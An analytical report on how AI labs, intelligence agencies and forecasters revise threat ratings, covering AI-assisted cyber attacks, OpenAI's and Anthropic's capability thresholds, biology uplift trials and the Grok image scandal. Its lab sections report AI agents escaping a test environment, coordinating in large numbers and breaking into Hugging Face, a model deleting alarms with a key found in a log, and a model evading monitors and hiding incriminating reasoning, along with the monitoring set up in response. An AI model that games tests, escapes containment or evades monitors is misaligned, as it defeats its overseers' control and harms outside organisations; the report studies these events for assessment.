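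The three-hour figure also needs a comparison, because it describes the faster cases and older automated programs can also exploit a known flaw within minutes of finding it. CISA said in its December alert that tools like ARTEX increase "the speed and scale of intrusions" compared with traditional campaigns, but Hindustan Times' account of the alert gives no figure for the increase.

There is better evidence that ARTEX widened access. Its users could download a framework, which GTG-1002 had to build for itself. The FBI said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Anthropic had suggested in November 2025 that less skilled groups might soon be able to do this, but it had no example. ARTEX makes that suggestion much more credible, although the users that CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Amazon identified were groups linked to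 China, at least some of which were probably already skilled.

The alert also showed that restricting the most capable model would not have prevented most of what the FBI described, because attackers evidently do not need it to exploit old flaws. Tests of American models could not have revealed this limit of safeguards. The US government had spent much of June trying to keep Claude Fable 5 from foreign users, but by the autumn attackers were breaking into organisations with cheap Chinese models that no American export control could withhold from them.

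Some officials and experts told the *New York Times* that successful breaches of several agencies at about the same time were unusual, and suggested that AI was making it easier for Chinese hackers to get in. That is a reasonable inference, but the November alert may also have led agencies to search their systems for traces of ARTEX. Such a search can uncover several break-ins within weeks even if they happened months apart.

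An assessor who already expected AI to speed up familiar attacks should therefore be more confident of this after ARTEX, and should raise the estimated threat to organisations with unrepaired flaws. The assessor has less reason to change the estimate for well-defended organisations. The reported breaches at the FBI and CIA would justify raising that estimate if the intruders had defeated strong protections, but the press accounts contain no explanation of how they got in.

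### Why American revisions are harder to measure

American analysts also have a probability scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015. It defines "likely" as 55–80%, close to the British range. On that scale, Gabbard's forecast means there is at least a 55% chance that AI will accelerate cyber threats. But she didn't say when or by how much, so almost any acceleration would fulfil the forecast. The NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 is also ambiguous, but it describes an event that will either happen or not. The FBI alerts mostly describe attacks that had already taken place, so a scale for forecasts is little help in comparing them.

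The order and contents of the Annual Threat Assessment also change with the administration. Gabbard told senators that the 2026 edition followed the priorities of Trump's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the differences between the 2024 and 2026 editions as a clear shift in how the intelligence agencies understand the world. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, also sees a structural shift in how the country frames technological rivalry. Both may be right, but a subject can also move up the document because the White House gives it higher priority.

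In 2024, intelligence officials repeatedly warned Congress about AI-made propaganda and election interference. Defense One found no meaningful mention of either in the 2026 threat assessment or at the accompanying hearing, after two years in which Republicans had dismantled government and university programmes against disinformation. AI had not become worse at producing fakes in that time. The day before the hearing, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, warned that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

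US agencies have also changed their name for the technology. The FBI's warning of 5 December described "SI-enabled" campaigns, where SI stands for "super intelligence". Skinner explains that a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". Official documents will now mention AI less often, and readers who take "super intelligence" literally may think the FBI has discovered something far more powerful than ARTEX running on a low-priced model.

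Officials can also describe the same danger in ways that sound contradictory. In early December, the National Security Agency called discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, Gulf News reports. A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. Both can be true if current encryption is safe today but will take years to replace. Readers could reach opposite conclusions about whether Washington had raised its assessment, depending on which statement they saw.

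## What makes an AI lab raise a model's cyber risk level?

Some AI labs tell the public in advance what evidence would change their assessments, which intelligence agencies seldom do. The labs' safety policies define capability thresholds and explain how the lab will decide whether a model has reached one. This should make it easier to see whether a test or an incident raised a rating. OpenAI is the best case to examine because it raised its cyber rating twice between February and September 2026, and its own agents broke into another company in July.

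### How a threshold decision works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for cyber security.

A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

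OpenAI then decides in four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance which suggests that the model may have reached the level. They test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.
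3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report, and the group judges whether they reduce the risk enough.
4. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board itself can reverse it.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be enough.

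The group makes a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on test scores alone, and it can take into account how reliable the tests are. An incident could therefore influence a rating at the second step without changing any score, and outsiders would know this only if OpenAI gave the incident as a reason.

### When a lab can't rule a level out

Threshold tests are usually better at showing that a model has not reached a level than at showing that it has. OpenAI makes this point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It says that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such explicit rule, and the closest it comes is a promise to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to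 cross a threshold.

A hypothetical example shows the reasoning behind this precautionary rule. Suppose OpenAI thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being High. A High model would have a 95% chance of passing all the tests, and a weaker model 30%. If the model fails any of them, the probability that it is High drops to about 2%, and OpenAI can reasonably rule out a High rating. If it passes them all, the probability rises only to about 44%.

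At 44%, the model is still more likely not to be High. But if leaving a High model unprotected would be 20 times as bad as protecting a weaker one unnecessarily, the safeguards are worth having whenever the probability that the model is High is above about 5%.

A rating reached in this way depends on the tests as well as the model. If the tests have become too easy, a lab may have to treat a model as High only because it has no harder tests. A better test could later lower the rating. An advisory group that has just seen a frightening incident might also change its standard by wanting more evidence before it rules a level out.

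### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign the same month, but the rise in scores was reason enough for the prediction without the incident.

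On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose its tests by studying past cyber attacks that caused severe harm. OpenAI found that each attack had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It picked one test for each. Past incidents therefore influenced what OpenAI measured but had no effect on any model's score.

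| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, on simulated networks | Automating a whole attack | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. Its predecessor had not been consistent enough, but the two models' scores on CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, differ by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck.

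The improvement on the simulated networks is more convincing. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers told them which memory addresses to use, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked out an approach itself. However, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the score doesn't measure how reliably it succeeds. The networks also lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target.

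Outside tests gave less support for a High rating. The testing firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the new model did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%), and it solved none of Irregular's longer scenarios, which require planning an attack in several stages. Automating whole attacks is one of the two ways to reach High, so the failure on the longer scenarios counts against the rating.

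OpenAI accepted that strong results on its three tests were necessary but not sufficient for High, and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), in which he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only the post would think OpenAI had shown that the model reached the threshold, but OpenAI had only been unable to rule this out.

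### Astra and the Critical rating

Six months later, OpenAI used the same words about a higher threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts, and it gave no scores.

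By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

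Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra produced a web page file that let it run commands on the computer of anyone who opened the file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results come much closer to the definition of Critical than results on a simulated network come to the definition of High. They still fall somewhat short, because the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems and OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, though it may have had further results that it did not publish. Irregular's own study of Astra that month found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, so the rating involved a judgement about what counts as hardened.

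OpenAI also applied the precautionary rule less fully than in February. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. When it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements but continued other work on the model. OpenAI issued the formal rating 25 days later and released the model two days after that.

Whether this kept OpenAI's earlier promises is debatable. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that its August requirements were those safeguards. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

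### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, between the two ratings, OpenAI agents escaped from the environment of a cyber security test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research non-profit, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

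AI agents carried out this attack unprompted, so it was not a misuse incident, and it is better evidence about OpenAI's containment than about what a criminal could do with its products. According to OpenAI, later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before. In February, it recorded that GPT-5.3-Codex had twice exploited weaknesses in the test equipment instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model had set off too many alarms to finish the exercise. It found a key in a log, used it to delete the alarms, and completed the task. After OpenAI repaired the fault, the model kept trying similar things without success.

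An assessor who had read about this in February should already have expected capable models to attack the test itself, but those models had stayed inside the test environment. The events of July showed that agents could get out, work together in large numbers and harm a real company, which justified much less confidence in OpenAI's containment.

The break-in is also some evidence of capability, since Hugging Face was a real company and not a simulation. But OpenAI did not give it as a reason for the Critical rating. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, it cited tests and expert assessments, and Astra had not taken part in the attack. The attack may still have made OpenAI more cautious or quicker to publish, but Astra's results on browsers and operating systems would have justified a higher rating than Sol's even without it.

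### What changed after the attack

The attack had a clear effect on how OpenAI trained and tested its models. The table separates the reasons OpenAI gave for each decision.

| Date (2026) | Stated reason | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | The attack on Hugging Face | Stop research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then restore them one by one under new controls |
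| 7 August | Astra's test results | Add stricter security and monitoring for Astra |
| 18 August | Both | Announce a two-week pause in some training, keep the largest planned run on hold, and promise to revise the framework |
| 28 August | New requirements in place | Restart the large run |
| 1 September | More tests of Astra | Rate Astra Critical |
| 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Stop training and testing the most capable models |

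OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order of events. OpenAI first introduced strict controls because the attack had exposed weaknesses, and strengthened them soon after, when it found that Astra might be Critical.

The two causes led to separate changes in OpenAI's monitoring rules. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. After the 7 August finding about Astra, OpenAI added a rule that it must monitor Astra whenever the model uses tools for any purpose.

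These rules are demanding, which suggests that OpenAI didn't adopt them only for good publicity. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that attack, so the system should at least detect it.

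The incident of 20 September was a fairer test of OpenAI's safeguards. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting, even though OpenAI had strengthened its network controls over the summer. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

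The monitoring may also become less effective over time. It relies partly on reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

By November, OpenAI had decided to train its leading models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the attack showed why the company should not rely on closed test environments alone. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. It also uses safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

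Not all of this came from technical lessons. OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems that month, and linked the access to its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September. California had just sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI had promised outside evaluators before the state sued.

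Who did the assessing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks just before its most serious rating decision.

### Anthropic's incidents and ratings

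Anthropic made its largest policy change in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Competition prompted this change, which affected what Anthropic would do about a dangerous model but not how capable any model was.

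On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber security tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Like the attack on Hugging Face, these were unprompted acts by agents, but they may reveal less about the models' behaviour. If a badly configured test leads a model to a real company, the model may reasonably treat the company as part of the exercise.

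Anthropic's response resembled OpenAI's. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic also rates the overall risk from misalignment, which is roughly the risk that a model will cause harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" for July's Opus 5 and "low" for September's Opus 5.5. The higher rating does not by itself show that the incidents made Anthropic more worried.

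The two ratings are for different models, though. Opus 5.5 is more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage even if it misbehaves no more often. Anthropic's ratings alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the new model and how much from what Anthropic learned over the summer. A higher rating for Opus 5 itself would have been much clearer evidence of a reassessment.

An incident like those in July is more relevant to a misalignment rating than to a cyber threshold, because a cyber threshold concerns what a model can do, while a misalignment rating also depends on what it tends to do unasked. Testers might expect an agent to leave its permitted area once in 100,000 tasks, then find that it does so once in 1,000. They should then raise its misalignment rating, even if its hacking skills are exactly what they expected.

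### Did either lab re-rate a released model?

These incidents do not appear to have led either lab to raise the cyber capability rating of a model already on the market. On 7 August, more than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI updated Astra's system card several times up to 29 September, but the card records no change to the model's cyber rating after the incident of 20 September.

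OpenAI did learn something new about Sol, even though the model's capability had not changed. It took the hardest tasks from the test that the agents had been taking in July and added decoys, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI published this as evidence that Astra was better behaved.

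The result concerned behaviour, so it did not require a new cyber rating for Sol, but it did justify the closer monitoring that OpenAI had introduced. The comparison with Astra needs some caution. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a test with no failures does not show that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model needs a new assessment when OpenAI releases or updates it, or when its conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, OpenAI promises to review them. The framework does not list incidents as a reason to reconsider a capability rating, although OpenAI does review its evaluations as people find new ways to get more out of a model.

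OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further and lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for the company's risk assessments. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it gives a serious incident as an example of what could undermine the case for accepting a model's risks. OpenAI would then make a new assessment and update its report on the model "as appropriate". The update could change the overall risk judgement without changing the capability rating.

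Other labs' policies are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite.

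Several of the study's main findings are relevant to whether incidents trigger a reassessment, though none is directly about it. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what they would do after an incident or to prove that they had broken a promise. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

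Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company may need new safeguards even if its model's capabilities stay the same, because attackers find new methods and better tools. On that view, the labs were right to change their protections first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that labs' policies typically set out when evaluations must happen, such as during training and before and after deployment, and include plans for periodic updates. A fixed schedule prevents a lab from ignoring inconvenient evidence for long, but it can also leave an old rating in place for months after an incident.

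The consequences of a rating may also depend on competitors. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. Astra could then keep its Critical rating with weaker safeguards.

A California law now requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of them, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to keep them vague, since a specific promise, such as re-rating a model within 30 days of any serious incident, would be easy to enforce.

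## Do biology and image generation show the same pattern?

There is no public record of anyone carrying out a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack with an AI model's help, but AI labs have still raised their biology ratings. Sexualised images made with AI are so common that users of a social network have seen the harm themselves. The two fields show how people reassess AI when incidents are much rarer, or much easier to see, than in cyber security.

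### A drug-design program turned towards poisons

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software suggests molecules that could make good drugs and normally avoids toxic ones. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues made it favour toxic ones. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

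The company already had this capability, since it had used the same software in its ordinary search for medicines, but its scientists had not considered how people could misuse it. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their paper: "The thought had never previously struck us."

Their demonstration showed that skilled people could redirect such a tool quickly and cheaply. It did not show that anyone could make a weapon this way, because the scientists did not make or test any of the molecules. The software's predictions could be wrong, and an attacker would still have to produce the substance and find a way to use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not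 work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the software could still speed up weapons development.

Both may be right, because the software helps with only one part of the work. It is also unclear how much that part matters to an attacker who could choose an existing nerve agent. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the fear of AI inventing new agents, "as if we didn't already have enough of them".

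Officials still took an interest. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists a White House briefing in March 2022, a talk in June to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons), an invitation from a Pentagon agency in August, and a phone call from the FBI. The list is good evidence that the demonstration drew attention to an existing tool, but it does not show that the demonstration led any government to change a rule or a formal rating.

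Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought new regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology readily leads to weapons. The scientists wanted developers to control who could use such models. They had left details out of their paper, and Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then removed more. He later asked whether they should have published it.

### Higher ratings without an attack

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse and theft, known as AI Safety Level 3. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but could not rule it out.

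Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main pieces of evidence. Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stood in for weapons work. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

These results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it proved to need protection, partly to gain practice, so Opus 4 would probably have had the protections even with somewhat lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not get them. Public attention can't explain that difference, because Anthropic released both models in the same week.

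In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of eight to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Because the trial compared Claude users with people who had only the internet, it measured uplift, but only in planning. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

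OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs, as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose the rating as a precaution, as it later did with its first High rating in cyber security.

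ChatGPT agent got four of 10 questions right on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3 model, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The gap is large, but the test is very small. OpenAI also warns that a model with web access may find answers online instead of working them out. A novice could also search the web without the model, so a score gained this way is weaker evidence of uplift.

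Easy tests make such precautionary ratings more likely. Epoch AI found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and for novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic has protected its strongest models as though they might have reached CB-1. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These two judgements are compatible if the model mainly helps experts do known work faster. The wording of a threshold matters a lot, because an official who read only one of these judgements could be worried or reassured, depending on which one it was.

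### A trial in a real laboratory

Most of the tests behind these ratings took place on a computer or on paper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models could enable people with limited training to do computer-based biology tasks at least as well as experts. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

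*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants had safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

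The study mainly measured how many people completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

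Participants' partial progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. But participants struggled to get accurate answers for the hardest work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and more experienced users may do better.

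### Did anyone revise an estimate?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have lowered a biology rating because of the trial. But the trial was directly relevant to at least Anthropic, because participants could use Claude Opus 4, most were undergraduates, and Anthropic's threshold concerned people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic had said in May 2025 that it might remove Opus 4's protections if the model turned out not to have crossed the threshold.

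Anthropic could reasonably reply that the trial did not settle this. The threshold does not specify how much help counts as significant, so it is unclear whether a gain of 1.4 times meets it. By the time the results came out in February 2026, both companies had also released stronger models.

Forecasters did revise their estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's results from 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

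The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the new evidence about capability lowered the group's threat assessment.

But such small probabilities are hard to estimate consistently. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When later asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters gave a median risk estimate of 0.7%. The imagined trial involved newer models and a larger benefit from AI, which may explain part of the difference.

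An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already could.

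Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that they should have multiplied their estimate by five on hearing about o3, but the survey does not show that they did. The median was again 0.3% in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which began after the o3 finding. This is weak evidence, because that survey had different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but it suggests that a high score may look less alarming once a model has achieved it. The laboratory trial gives some support to that attitude, because its participants could use o3 and the AI group was still no more likely to complete the core tasks.

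The experts also thought safeguards mattered a great deal. Their median risk estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%, if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In image generation, the harm was clear before anyone had published a rating. Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode in August 2025. A journalist soon reported that it had made a topless video of a famous singer without being asked for nudity.

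In late December, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking the company's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok replied publicly with edited images that showed women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or more revealing clothing.

The scandal showed that Grok's safeguards were weak, that many people wanted such images, and that anyone with a photograph on X could be targeted. It revealed little about what image models could do. Access had changed more than capability, because users no longer had to find a special program. xAI may have improved the image model since August, but the misuse did not depend on any improvement.

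xAI first restricted access. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which makes users easier to identify but still lets them create the images. About a week later, after more criticism, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This was a new safeguard, and xAI could have added it in August.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Both asked whether X had met its existing legal duties to deal with illegal content. They did not have to decide how capable Grok was, or whether it gave users more uplift than older programs.

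The Grok scandal's role in the legal bans varies from place to place. In Britain, it sped up planned changes to the law more than it prompted new ones. Parliament had made it a crime in 2025 to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the scandal. The government had also announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, shortly before the scandal.

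The link is stronger in the European Union. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Legislators added one after the Grok scandal, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The order of events does not prove that Grok was the only cause, but none of the evidence suggests that a sudden advance in image models prompted the ban.

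### Common harms and rare ones

Biology and image generation differ partly because years without a rare event, such as a human-caused epidemic, provide little evidence about its probability. Suppose an official thinks the annual chance of such an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. Ten years without one would have a probability of 97% under the lower figure and 86% under the higher one. By Bayes' rule, those ten years should reduce the official's confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 47%. A single epidemic in one year would raise it from 50% to 83%, but only after the harm had occurred, so anyone who wants to know sooner has to rely on tests and expert judgement.

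A regulator can learn a lot about sexualised images from a few days of posts. In their international agenda for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a steep rise in misuse incidents involving cyber attacks, nudification and other sexual abuse material, but describe the biological danger in terms of test scores and safeguards that people can get around. They ask for more studies of uplift in biology, but consider the science on image abuse comparatively mature and think the main problem there is getting companies to adopt what already works.

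Cyber security has features of both biology and image generation. Attacks are common, but victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, and the severe attacks that labs' thresholds cover are rare. The table compares some of the cases.

| Case | Was the system new? | What came first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery software, 2022 | No | A demonstration | Officials took an interest |
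| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Tests and expert judgement | Anthropic added protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Tests and expert judgement | OpenAI rated it High |
| Claude Code and GTG-1002, November 2025 | No | A misuse incident | Anthropic improved detection and described a greater threat |
| Grok, January 2026 | Mostly no | Widespread misuse | xAI added safeguards, and legislators passed or sped up bans |
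| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Tests and expert judgement | OpenAI rated it Critical in cyber security |

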